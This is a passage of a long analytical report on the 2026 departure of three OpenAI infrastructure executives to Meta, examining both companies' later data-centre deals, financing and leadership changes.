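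OpenAI announced that it was pausing its British data-centre project on the same Thursday that The Information reported the departures. Munene put both events in one headline, and Hoodline described them under a heading about OpenAI pausing projects and reshaping teams. Presenting the events together makes them look like parts of one retreat.

The order of events makes a direct link unlikely. Hoeschele had already gone by Thursday, and Hemani and Saharan had already told their colleagues they were leaving, so the public announcement can't have caused any of them to resign. They could have learned of the pause earlier, inside the company, but no report says so or connects any of them with the British project. Hoeschele's group managed agreements with cloud companies, so it may have dealt with Nscale, the project's British supplier, but the accounts of its work mention only larger partners.

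Stargate UK was also a very small part of these executives' work. At its full planned size, it would have drawn less than 1% of the 10 GW that OpenAI first set out to secure, so losing it would have made little difference to their jobs. It also seems unlikely that their departure forced the pause, since none of the reasons that OpenAI and its critics gave involved staff.

The two events could still have a common cause. Outlook Business attributes the pause to OpenAI's efforts to limit spending before a listing, and the same pressure might have encouraged the three executives to leave. But that pressure had been building for months, and it could equally link their departures to Lightcap's change of role six days earlier or to the March decision not to expand the Abilene campus. OpenAI was changing so much that spring that an executive who left in almost any week would have seemed to be reacting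 to something.

Senior people rarely agree to join a competitor and resign within a day or two, so the three had probably been talking to Meta since March or earlier. Linking the departures to the pause in the British project would require evidence that one of them knew of the pause by then and that it affected his decision.

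## OpenAI's data-centre programme after the departures

OpenAI kept signing large data-centre deals after Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan left. By the end of August 2026 it had announced campuses in Georgia and Ohio whose planned capacity exceeded its original goal of 10 GW. It is harder to tell whether the company became slower at opening data centres, because a large site takes two or three years to secure and build. Any building that could open in 2026 was already under way when the three left.

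### Norway

OpenAI's first setback after the departures was the loss of a prospective data-centre lease in Norway. Nscale, its partner in the paused Stargate UK project, was developing a 230 MW site at Narvik, in the north of the country, and OpenAI had discussed leasing roughly half of it under the name Stargate Norway. The two companies could not agree on terms. By 16 April, a week after The Information reported the departures, Microsoft was taking the capacity instead, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026).

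OpenAI denied that it was leaving Norway. Its spokesperson said the company would get computing power there through Microsoft and called this more financially efficient, because the spending would count toward OpenAI's existing commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services. At the earlier estimate of nearly $12 billion a year per gigawatt, leasing half of the Narvik site directly would have added about $1.4 billion a year to OpenAI's obligations.

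The Azure commitment is enough to explain the outcome of the talks with Nscale. Hoeschele's departure could have hurt them, since his group had managed the agreements with cloud companies. But a lease of this size usually takes months to negotiate, and any disagreement about terms probably began while he was still at OpenAI.

### The joint venture and the 10 GW goal

In late April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the Stargate joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle in favour of large separate deals. One person involved with Stargate said the company had "sidelined first-party data centres", and a person familiar with Microsoft's decision in Norway said some partners felt "let down and misled". Another source preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because Microsoft was more creditworthy. Tom's Hardware reproduces the report's main points.

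These sources were unnamed, and people who have lost a tenant may be unusually critical. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told the newspaper on the record that only "the financing environment for OpenAI" had changed since the British commitments. He too had an interest in the matter, since OpenAI had blamed British energy costs and regulation for its pause. OpenAI replied that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy", which did not contradict the report and confirmed that the name no longer referred to one joint company.

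On 29 April OpenAI announced that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. It had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. It also wrote, "Our strategy has not changed".

The Financial Times was describing who builds and owns the data centres, while OpenAI's 10 GW goal counts signed contracts, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) shows. Contracts with Oracle counted too, so OpenAI could drop the joint venture and still reach the goal early. OpenAI's claim that its strategy was unchanged holds only if the strategy was to get more compute by any route. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its "financing models and partnership structures may evolve", although they had already changed by then.

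Epoch AI estimated in April that the American Stargate campuses had 0.6 GW running, about 6% of the contracted total, all of it at Abilene. Including cloud companies' other data centres, OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene on NVIDIA's GB200 systems. If Crusoe finishes the original eight buildings there by the end of 2026, as it expected to in March, the campus will reach about 1.2 GW.

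Most of the other sites were years from completion. In September, 鲍 and 张 reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that OpenAI's contracts with Oracle came to 6 GW, most of which was still in development (*报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*).

The April milestone is also poor evidence of how OpenAI managed without the three executives. OpenAI added the 3 GW over 90 days, and about 70 of those days had passed before The Information reported that the executives were leaving. Hoeschele's partnerships group probably negotiated some of the contracts for that capacity.

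### Who took over the work

Sachin Katti already ran the organisation, and OpenAI did not plan to replace Hoeschele directly. In July, Uday Ruddarraju became chief technology officer for compute. He had joined OpenAI a year earlier, after running infrastructure at Elon Musk's xAI, where he worked on training Grok 3 across 100,000 GPUs.

Chris Malone, the head of data centres, left in August after 17 months. Spas Lazarov, the former Apple director, took over data-centre engineering, and Brent Mayo, another former xAI executive, took over building and delivery. TechRadar listed Ruddarraju as head of the data-centre team and also mentioned a chief technology officer whom OpenAI would not name. Constantin later identified that officer as Ruddarraju.

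| Work | After the March reorganisation | Late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | Katti | Katti, with Ruddarraju as technology chief for compute |
| Partnerships | Hoeschele | Apparently Katti and the business managers under him |
| Design and engineering | Malone and Adrian Caulfield | Lazarov |
| Sites and construction | Nick Saddock | Mayo, for building and delivery |

The two columns do not match exactly because OpenAI changed the jobs as well as the people. It told TechCrunch that it had "recently reorganized" its infrastructure organisation to support the scale and pace of its work, and that the data-centre team had clear leadership. Caulfield and Saddock may have stayed on in less prominent positions.

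On 14 October Bloomberg reported that Ruddarraju would take over compute and infrastructure. Katti was to leave his role within weeks and stay on as an adviser. The business leaders who had worked under him kept their jobs. Since July Katti had also been running GPT-Infra, a project that uses OpenAI's models for tasks such as designing semiconductors. Richard Ho, the head of OpenAI's chip work, took over that project.

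Ruddarraju said he would now have to spend more time on the commercial side. Six months after Hoeschele left, the senior person responsible for partnerships was therefore an engineer who had mostly done other work. The managers below him provided some continuity, but OpenAI does not seem to have found another dealmaker of Hoeschele's rank.

Heyde, Hoeschele, Malone and Katti all held leading positions in OpenAI's data-centre work at the start of 2026, and by the autumn all four had left those positions or were about to. Business Insider counted 13 senior departures across the company by 21 August, before Malone's. Greg Brockman objected to the attention, telling the Wall Street Journal that at OpenAI "every departure gets scrutinized". His objection is fair for any single resignation, but replacing nearly all the leaders of one programme in a year is unusual. This turnover also makes it difficult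 to isolate the effect of the three departures to Meta.

### The Georgia campus

On 22 July OpenAI announced a data-centre campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, Georgia. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes the campus, named Project Camellia, as one the company is "designing and developing" itself. Georgia Power is to supply 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032.

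The plan calls for four buildings on 1,400 acres and a 25-year power agreement, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). Georgia Power can cut its deliveries by up to 1,000 MW, nearly a third of the total, when demand is high. When it does, OpenAI will have to pause some of its work or move it elsewhere. This arrangement lets a utility accept a very large customer without building enough power stations to serve everyone at full load on the hottest days.

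OpenAI committed to invest $20 billion in the county to obtain local incentives, while Katti expected the full 3.2 GW to cost more than $30 billion. Both figures appear in *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. They are compatible if the $20 billion is a minimum.

Neither figure can include most of the chips. Spending $30 billion on 3.2 GW works out to a little over $9 billion per gigawatt, less than the earlier estimate of $15 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and standard equipment. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a fully equipped 3.2 GW campus would cost $160 billion.

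Katti said that OpenAI had learned from two or three generations of data centres how to cut costs and construction time, and now wanted to lead the design. The company also intends to publish its designs for buildings, hardware and networks, as Meta did with its Open Compute Project in 2011. The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre* describes the published blueprints as one of two things that set the project apart. Publishing them would help OpenAI, which still expects others to do much of the building, because any developer could then follow its specifications.

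OpenAI's effort to win over local residents was also unusual. The company promised $80 million in community benefits, a yearly independent audit and full payment of its own electricity costs, and it invited residents to an open house the day after the announcement. It wrote that "showing up early is the right way to build trust", but residents had reason to doubt that it had done so. *OpenAI in Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that non-disclosure agreements had kept the negotiations secret and that the plan took the county by surprise. Rapid growth was already straining the area's water, electricity and labour.

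Because of that secrecy, it is unclear when the talks began. OpenAI announced the project three and a half months after the departures were reported, a short time to find 1,400 acres and agree terms for 3.2 GW of power. The search may well have started before Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan left, though no report connects them with it.

### The Ohio campus and NVIDIA's guarantee

A larger announcement followed on 17 August. OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT power at the PORTS-Pike campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that also owns the Milam County campus in Texas, will build, own and operate the campus. According to OpenAI (2026), the lease is for 20 years and OpenAI will pay only as completed capacity becomes available.

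The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, largely on existing power infrastructure. The rest depends on new power plants and transmission lines, with construction continuing until 2032. According to NVIDIA (2026), the total is at least 10 GW of new generation to support 8 GW of computing equipment. At least 9.2 GW of that generation would come from natural gas, according to a Department of Energy document quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026).

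The Department of Energy announced plans for a 10 GW data centre at the campus site in March, as Scioto Post's *Massive AI Data Center Planned for Southern Ohio Former Uranium Site* (2026) reported at the time. The three executives' departures were not yet public. OpenAI signed as a tenant in August.

OpenAI's promise to pay rent for 20 years was not enough for lenders, because the company loses money. NVIDIA therefore agreed to cover part of the loss if OpenAI fails to pay. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gives the weak credit of fast-growing AI labs as the reason. Weak credit had also stopped OpenAI from building its own data centres in 2025.

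The guarantee applies to the first 4.25 GW, and NVIDIA has capped it at $105 billion. The July reports had given a figure of $250 billion. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains what happens after a default. Suppose NVIDIA has guaranteed a value of $10 billion for one of the leases and OpenAI stops paying. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. If the sale brings in $7 billion, NVIDIA pays the remaining $3 billion. OpenAI then owes NVIDIA that $3 billion but, having just defaulted, may be unable to pay it.

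NVIDIA says its support covers defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a residual value. Its filing with the American securities regulator, quoted by Universal Asset Owners, measures the shortfall against the "guaranteed minimum value of a lease", and the value of a lease depends on the payments due under it. Dina's article therefore draws too sharp a distinction when it describes the support as a guarantee of the buildings' value and not of OpenAI's rent.

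The yearly costs estimated earlier were about $2 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and standard equipment, and $1.3 billion per gigawatt for electricity. At those rates, the $105 billion guarantee would cover the first 4.25 GW for roughly seven to eight years, which is a large part, but not all, of a 20-year commitment.

In return, NVIDIA becomes the only supplier of AI chips for at least the first 4.25 GW. It expects each generation of chips installed there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. It will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

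Critics again called the financing circular. NVIDIA denied this, saying that OpenAI would pay the lease. That is true as long as OpenAI can pay. If it can't, NVIDIA may have to cover the loss just as one of its largest customers stops buying chips. NVIDIA replies that its chips are so widely used that other companies could take over the site. This is plausible if OpenAI fails for reasons of its own, but if the cause is a general fall in demand for AI, SB Energy will have trouble finding another tenant.

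Much of the money had still not been raised in August. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) cited people with knowledge of the matter who said the financing structure was not yet defined. SB Energy might sell shares to the public, SoftBank might invest directly, and loans and perhaps bonds would follow. OpenAI and NVIDIA did not say in their announcements who would own the chips, which will cost much more than the buildings.

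### Whether OpenAI had returned to building

Constantin calls the Georgia site the first that OpenAI "designed and led itself". OpenAI already controlled the design at Milam County, so leading the development is the newer role. The Georgia plan, unlike the Ohio one, meets the definition of a first-party data centre because OpenAI is to lead the development.

| | Abilene, Texas | Milam County, Texas | Effingham County, Georgia | Pike County, Ohio |
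|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 1.2 GW | 1 GW | 3.2 GW of total power | 8 GW of IT power |
| Developer | Crusoe | SB Energy | OpenAI, with partners to be chosen | SB Energy |
| Owner | Crusoe, which leases to Oracle | SB Energy | Not settled | SB Energy |
| Design | OpenAI has some say | OpenAI controls it | OpenAI leads it | OpenAI works with NVIDIA, on NVIDIA's platform |
| OpenAI's position | Uses Oracle's servers | Long lease | Lead developer | 20-year lease |

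The Georgia campus may meet the definition as planned but not as built. When OpenAI announced the project, it had not chosen a financing or development partner, and Katti was still looking for companies to help pay for and build it. He said OpenAI might operate part of the campus itself. OpenAI listed financing and the operating model among the work still to be done. A partner that supplies most of the $30 billion may ask to own the buildings. The arrangement would then closely resemble the one in Milam County, where OpenAI also started with its own plans but became SB Energy's tenant.

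OpenAI has less control in Ohio in one important respect, because it won't be able to use its own chips in the part of the campus reserved for NVIDIA. It is developing those chips with Broadcom, and 鲍 and 张 report that Broadcom was preparing to deploy 1.3 GW of the first generation in its 2027 financial year. OpenAI accepted the restriction in exchange for another company's credit.

Both projects still differ from the arrangement OpenAI favoured in the spring, which was to rent more servers from cloud companies. TechRadar reported in August that OpenAI was reviving plans to lease entire facilities, and described this as a shift from construction to procurement. That is accurate relative to OpenAI's ambitions of January 2025, but leasing a whole building gives OpenAI more control than renting servers from Oracle, because the tenant deals directly with the owner and usually chooses and runs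 the equipment.

By the autumn, OpenAI had partly returned to developing data centres itself. It wanted to design them and lead the development of at least one, but it still relied on others for most of the money. It owned no data centres as of March, according to Tom's Hardware, and neither of the new projects had clearly changed that.

### The spending forecasts rise again

In February OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Many people took this as a sign of restraint, but the figure soon changed.

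| Source of the estimate | When reported in 2026 | Amount up to 2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to investors | February | About $600 billion | Compute |
| OpenAI, reported by the Wall Street Journal | July | $750 billion | Compute, described in one account as cloud infrastructure |
| OpenAI's July presentation, reported by the Financial Times | September | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure |
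| The brokerage Bernstein | November | $614 billion | Contracts that OpenAI and its suppliers have disclosed |

Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, presents the July increase as an attempt to gain an advantage in AI companies' competition for compute, and notes that some people think the investments are too large. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in the same month for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that this figure may include more kinds of spending than the February total, which may explain some of the 43% difference. The Journal's figure makes it unlikely that this explains the whole difference.

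Spread evenly over five years, $856 billion is $171 billion a year. The $1.4 trillion plan that OpenAI gave up in February came to $175 billion a year. If the two totals are comparable, the company had apparently returned to nearly its old rate of spending within five months.

At the same time, OpenAI cut its forecast of cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes the drop to partners paying for much of the construction. Under the Ohio lease, for example, OpenAI owes nothing until SB Energy hands over finished capacity. OpenAI was also counting on revenue of $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times the $36 billion it expected for 2026, and it will still owe the rent if revenue falls short.

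Bernstein estimated that OpenAI could spend $614 billion on computing infrastructure through 2030, less than OpenAI's own estimate. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reports that the analyst Mark Moerdler added up the known agreements, including about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. Those three alone exceed $614 billion, but they run for five to eight years and some of the payments fall after 2030. Moerdler expected yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031. He assumed that every project would go ahead on schedule, so delays would lower the total through 2030. The gap between his estimate and OpenAI's suggests that the company was planning for capacity it had not yet contracted, or had not yet disclosed.

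### How much the loss of three people mattered

The programme kept growing because of demand for compute. 鲍 and 张 report that on 9 September an unnamed person told the New York Times that OpenAI still felt very short of compute. Jensen Huang had recently said that suppliers could meet only about 70% of the demand for NVIDIA's chips. With compute this scarce, OpenAI would have looked for more sites regardless of who ran its partnerships.

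Financing shaped how the deals were structured. It is the most likely reason for the change in Norway, and it is why the Ohio agreement included a guarantee from NVIDIA. OpenAI's plan to go public added to the pressure. The company had originally aimed to list in 2026 and filed confidentially in June, but in August Sarah Friar told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner. Until then, OpenAI depends on private investors and on partners with better credit.

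The change of strategy also began too early for the departures to have caused it. OpenAI had paused its own building plans in 2025 and reorganised its teams in March 2026. The later move back towards designing its own sites matches the assignment Katti reportedly had from the start. Hoeschele's departure may have given Katti more freedom, but there is no evidence that Hoeschele had opposed him.

This leaves little for the departures to explain, but they may still have harmed OpenAI. The most likely harms would be slightly worse terms, slower negotiations or a promising site that nobody pursued, and outsiders could not see any of these because the parties keep their contracts secret. On the Georgia campus, terms that were 1% worse would cost $300 million, far more than most companies would pay to keep three executives.

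The timing also makes the effect of the departures hard to see. Deals that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 may have depended on contacts and groundwork from before the three executives left in April. Any weakness in the team that replaced them would show first in the deals of 2027 and then in buildings due to open around 2029. By then, there will be other possible causes, including several more changes of leadership, late power plants, chip shortages and the cost of borrowing.

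## Meta's data-centre programme after the hires

Hardly anything is public about the work Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan have done at Meta. The main evidence that they went there is still Bloomberg's April 2026 report, which relied on unnamed people. No starting date, job title or manager seems to have become public for any of them since, and none appears to have given a talk or interview as a Meta employee.

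Which team they joined is also uncertain. Hoodline's *Bay Area AI Arms Race Heats Up* (2026), an article marked as AI-assisted, reports that they were expected to help build a Meta compute organisation "focused on scaling data centers and tightening supplier partnerships". This description closely matches the duties of Daniel Gross's planning group, but the writer could have taken it from Meta's January announcement.

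Nobody has publicly confirmed that all three are still at Meta. The company's job cuts in May affected about 8,000 employees, roughly a tenth of its workforce (Meta, 2026). Nothing connects the three with the cuts, and they would have been unlikely targets because Meta had only just hired them and was spending more on data centres every quarter.

### New leaders at Meta Compute

The managers above the former OpenAI executives are changing. In November 2026 Santosh Janardhan, who had run Meta Compute jointly with Gross since January, told employees in a memo that it was time to "pass the baton". Quasim (2026) reports in *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down* that he will leave in early 2027 after more than 17 years and that he gave no specific reasons. Meta said he would stay for the handover and move into an advisory role on Meta Compute. It is unclear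 how long he will keep that role.

His successor, Dave Brown, joined Meta in July 2026 as vice president of infrastructure after nearly 19 years at Amazon, where he worked extensively on its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Amazon Web Services rents computing capacity to other companies, and Meta was reportedly planning to do the same by the time Brown arrived. That may have been one reason Meta chose him, though in his memo Janardhan praised Brown more generally for building dependable infrastructure.

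EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026) describes Dina Powell McCormick as leading Meta Compute with Gross, while Brown runs infrastructure within it. In January, Janardhan and Gross were the leaders, and Powell McCormick's role was to work closely with them. If the new description is exact, a former banker whose job is to find money and deal with governments now co-leads the programme. The wording may only be loose, since Meta does not seem to have announced a change in her position.

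If the three former OpenAI executives work for Gross, these changes do not affect their immediate leadership. If Saharan joined the engineering side, which is possible given his technical background, he will soon be under Brown instead of Janardhan.

### The budget for 2026

Meta raised the bottom of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure three times during the year, and the top once.

| Month of forecast | Expected capital expenditure in 2026 | Midpoint |
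|---|---|---|
| January | $115–135 billion | $125 billion |
| April | $125–145 billion | $135 billion |
| July | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion |
| October | $135–145 billion | $140 billion |

The largest change to Meta's spending forecast came in late April, less than three weeks after the hires were reported, and Meta attributed it mainly to component prices. The top of the forecast range has stayed at $145 billion since then. Companies usually narrow their forecasts during the year as their costs become clearer, so the later changes do not show that Meta had decided to build more, let alone that the new hires had persuaded it to.

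Meta's actual spending rose from $19.8 billion in the first quarter to $31.1 billion in the second and $34.9 billion in the third, according to its accounts and *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That comes to about $86 billion in nine months, so Meta would have to spend $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of the October range and $59 billion to reach the top. The jump is plausible because Meta expected more of its own facilities to open late in the year, and the chips, which cost more than the buildings, go in last.

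Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted by Gerut, expected technology companies' capital spending on infrastructure to grow from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate from the middle of its October range, it would reach about $213 billion, though this is an illustration and not Meta's own forecast.

### Capacity from Crusoe

In June Meta signed agreements with the developer Crusoe for about 1.6 GW at two sites, in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) attributes these details to a Bloomberg report that cited people familiar with the matter. Crusoe already had deals with Oracle, Microsoft and Google for three other campuses.

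Stan describes the agreements as a way for Meta to draw computing power from Crusoe, which could mean renting finished servers or leasing buildings with power. Based on the yearly costs estimated earlier, 1.6 GW of finished servers would cost Meta about $19 billion a year. Buildings and electricity alone would cost about $5 billion a year, but Meta would then have to buy roughly $56 billion worth of chips and related hardware.

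No published source links the former OpenAI executives to Meta's June agreements with Crusoe, which also developed the Abilene campus that OpenAI uses. Meta had already been talking to Crusoe in March, before the hires, about the extra space at Abilene, so it did not need them to make an introduction.

The three could still have been useful. OpenAI had discussed the Abilene expansion with Crusoe from mid-2025, so Hoeschele may well have known Crusoe's executives and how they priced a site. But the agreements came only ten weeks after Bloomberg reported the hires, and a contract for 1.6 GW normally takes longer than that to negotiate. A duty of confidentiality to OpenAI might also have limited what Hoeschele could tell Meta.

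### Hyperion and El Paso

Meta's largest project is Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. On 13 July the company announced that it would invest more than $50 billion there and that the campus would eventually provide over 5 GW. The budget had been more than $10 billion when Meta disclosed the project in late 2024 and $27 billion in 2025, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*.

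The local utility, Entergy, is to build ten power plants for the campus and reportedly more than 100 miles of transmission lines. It also plans 1.5 GW of solar generation and storage.

The $50 billion excludes chips, and Bloomberg reported that processors and related items would bring the total to $250 billion. Buildings, power and cooling account for a fifth of that total. For 5 GW, the total comes to $50 billion per gigawatt, the lower end of the range NVIDIA's chief executive gave in 2025.

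Meta shares ownership of Hyperion with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which took an 80% stake in 2025 and contributed $7 billion in cash. World Finance had put the equity in the financing at $3 billion, so part of Blue Owl's contribution was probably borrowed. Deutscher reports that Blue Owl's role in the expansion is unclear. The 2025 arrangement was for a project about half as expensive as the expanded one, and Meta will have to pay for the rest if Blue Owl or another investor doesn't.

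On 28 July Meta announced a similar venture with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to build $14B El Paso data center campus with BlackRock* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Meta contributes $2.3 billion of physical assets, including buildings already under construction.
- BlackRock invests $4.9 billion and also pays Meta $1 billion.
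- BlackRock owns 80% of the campus and Meta owns 20%.
- Meta is the only user from 2028. Its first lease lasts four years, and it can renew the lease four times.

After the $1 billion payment, Meta's net contribution is $1.3 billion, close to a fifth of what the two companies put in. Their contributions cover about half of the $14 billion budget. The venture will presumably borrow most of the rest, as the Hyperion venture did.

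The El Paso budget covers buildings, power, cooling and networking, but not chips. It comes to $14 billion per gigawatt, compared with the roughly $10 billion Meta expects to spend on each of its other 1 GW campuses, in Ohio, Indiana and Canada. SiliconANGLE suggests that Meta may be planning a more advanced design in El Paso.

The lease lets Meta leave the campus after four years or stay for many more. This flexibility suits the approach that Susan Li, the finance chief, had described in January. A short first term can also reduce the debt-like obligation that Meta records in its accounts, since accountants count a renewal only when the tenant is reasonably certain to use it.

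If Meta left after four years, the venture would need another tenant for a very large and specialised building. BlackRock, as the main owner, would bear most of any loss unless Meta has promised to cover any fall in value, much as NVIDIA has promised SB Energy in Ohio. An investor would be unlikely to put $4.9 billion into a building with a four-year lease without some such protection.

The three projects leave Meta with different amounts of control.

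| | Childress and Warrenton | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 1.6 GW together | More than 5 GW when complete | 1 GW |
| Meta's role | Customer of Crusoe | Developer and minority owner, with Blue Owl as majority owner of the original project | Developer, 20% owner and tenant |
| Evidence | Unnamed people cited by Bloomberg | Meta's announcement | Meta's announcement |
| Stage by April 2026 | Meta and Crusoe had discussed a different site | Public since late 2024 | Construction had probably begun |

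Like Meta, OpenAI leases data centres from companies that own the buildings. But Meta chose partners to share the cost of projects it had already started with its own money, and OpenAI could not afford to start projects that way.

### Selling spare capacity

On 1 July, Bloomberg and CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta planned to sell its spare computing capacity. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services*, Meta could rent out the servers, as CoreWeave does, or charge customers to use AI models running on them. Bloomberg reported that the company was still deciding. By the end of the month, Meta was selling access to one of its own models, Muse Spark 1.1, which is a version of the second option.

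Meta was short of compute, but many of its new data centres would open only in 2027 or later, when it might not need them all. On the estimate given earlier, an idle gigawatt costs its owner nearly $900 million a month in capital charges. If Meta can rent out what it doesn't use, building too much will cost it less.

Meta's shares rose 8.8% that day, while CoreWeave's fell 13.9% and those of Nebius, a similar company, fell 17%. The reaction suggests that investors thought Meta had a good chance of taking customers from both. The idea of renting servers to other companies also partly answered Michael Burry's complaint that Meta was spending too much for the profit it would earn, since the rent would be a direct return on the servers.

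Customers often want capacity they can rely on for years, but Meta would want its servers back whenever its own needs grew. Meta also buys chips from Google, which runs a large cloud business, and Deutscher notes that it is unclear how competing with Google would affect that partnership.

Saharan had worked on Microsoft's cloud service, and Hoeschele had managed OpenAI's agreements with its cloud suppliers, so both would understand what companies renting AI servers want. No report says that either works on the plan, and Brown has far more experience of running a cloud business.

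### Raising money from shareholders

Meta's free cash flow fell to $784 million in the second quarter and to minus $2.1 billion in the third, when it spent more cash than it generated. Operations generated about $33 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second, so the third-quarter fall came from higher capital expenditure. Over the first nine months, free cash flow was still positive, at about $11 billion.

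The fourth quarter will probably be worse. If operations generated another $33 billion and capital expenditure was $49 billion to $59 billion, Meta would need $16 billion to $26 billion from other sources. The gap may be smaller, because advertisers spend more at the end of the year and Meta forecast revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion for the quarter, up from $64.6 billion.

Meta also took a $10 billion charge in the third quarter for a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety. In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties related to the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Meta plans to appeal the penalties, which equal about half of its capital expenditure for the first half of the year.

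On 26 October Meta announced that it would sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for data centres. *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a two-stage sale.

The first stage is worth $35 billion, with about $22.5 billion in common stock and the rest in depositary shares. Each depositary share represents a twentieth of a preferred share that will automatically turn into common stock on 15 August 2029. The banks handling the sale have the option to buy more.

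In the second stage, which begins early in 2027, Meta can sell up to $60 billion of shares gradually on the open market, so it can wait for a good price and stop if it no longer needs the money. The size of this stage implies that Meta expects to keep spending heavily in 2027.

In 2025 Meta spent $26 billion buying back its own shares, which gave each remaining shareholder a larger part of the company. Selling $95 billion of new stock would reduce existing shareholders' stakes. The sale would equal about 6% of Meta's market value at the mid-November share price, but it would pay for less than 2 GW of fully equipped data centres at $50 billion per gigawatt.

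NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the common stock. All three supply chips for AI data centres, so Meta may use some of their investment to buy equipment from them. Critics objected to similar circular funding in OpenAI's deals with NVIDIA. The objection is much weaker for Meta, because $5 billion is only about 5% of the planned sale and Meta has large profits.

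Meta's long-term debt also rose, from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion in June, when it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities. In late October S&P Global Ratings changed its outlook on Meta's AA- credit rating from stable to negative, citing the negative cash flow, according to EconoTimes. A negative outlook means a downgrade may follow, but AA- is still a very strong rating. OpenAI, by comparison, needed NVIDIA to guarantee part of its obligations before lenders would support the Ohio campus. If Hoeschele joined Meta because it was richer than OpenAI, that was still true, but Meta was no longer paying for everything out of its profits.

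### Prometheus and the projects begun before April

Most of the capacity in these announcements does not exist yet. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, gives a better idea of what Meta had running in 2026. In October, Lee and colleagues reported on Meta's engineering blog that the first phase was complete. Two years earlier, the site was an ordinary data centre that handled web traffic.

Prometheus now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, connected by miles of optical fibre so that they can work as a single machine. Some of the buildings are conventional data centres, some are designed for AI, and others are structures that Meta can put up quickly. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs.

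At Abilene's ratio of about 3 kilowatts per GPU, 200,000 GPUs would draw about 0.6 GW, as much as all the American Stargate campuses had running in April. The comparison is rough because Meta's number and mix of chips may differ, but it suggests that by October Meta had at least one cluster on the scale of OpenAI's flagship.

Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, which it released in October. Lee and colleagues report one interruption for every 47,000 hours of GPU time during the Muse Wonder runs, which would mean one about every 28 minutes on a job using 100,000 GPUs. More than 85% of the time in the first stage of training was still spent on useful work, as was more than 90% in the later reinforcement-learning stage, in which a model improves through trial and error. Later repairs raised the average time between interruptions to more than 54,000 GPU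 hours.

The three hires can have played little part in starting this first phase. Meta released Muse Spark, the first Muse model, on 8 April, the day before The Information reported their departures from OpenAI. If Meta trained the model on Prometheus, as the engineers' account implies, a substantial part of the cluster was running before any of the three could have started work at Meta.

Most of Meta's other sites were also under way before the hires. Hyperion was public more than a year earlier, and in February 2026 Meta broke ground in Indiana and signed its 6 GW agreement with AMD. In El Paso, Meta had $2.3 billion of physical assets to contribute by July, which it could hardly have accumulated in three months. Sites take years to secure, so a campus due in 2027 depends mainly on decisions made in 2024 and 2025, when Hoeschele and Saharan were working for OpenAI.

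New dealmakers can still improve a project already under way, for example by getting better prices from suppliers or finding an investor. They had the most opportunity to do this in the El Paso venture, because Meta and BlackRock had not yet signed the final agreement on 28 July, more than three months after the hires were reported. Hemani had also managed infrastructure financing at OpenAI. But Meta had arranged a very similar deal with Blue Owl in 2025, so it already had people who knew how to do it.
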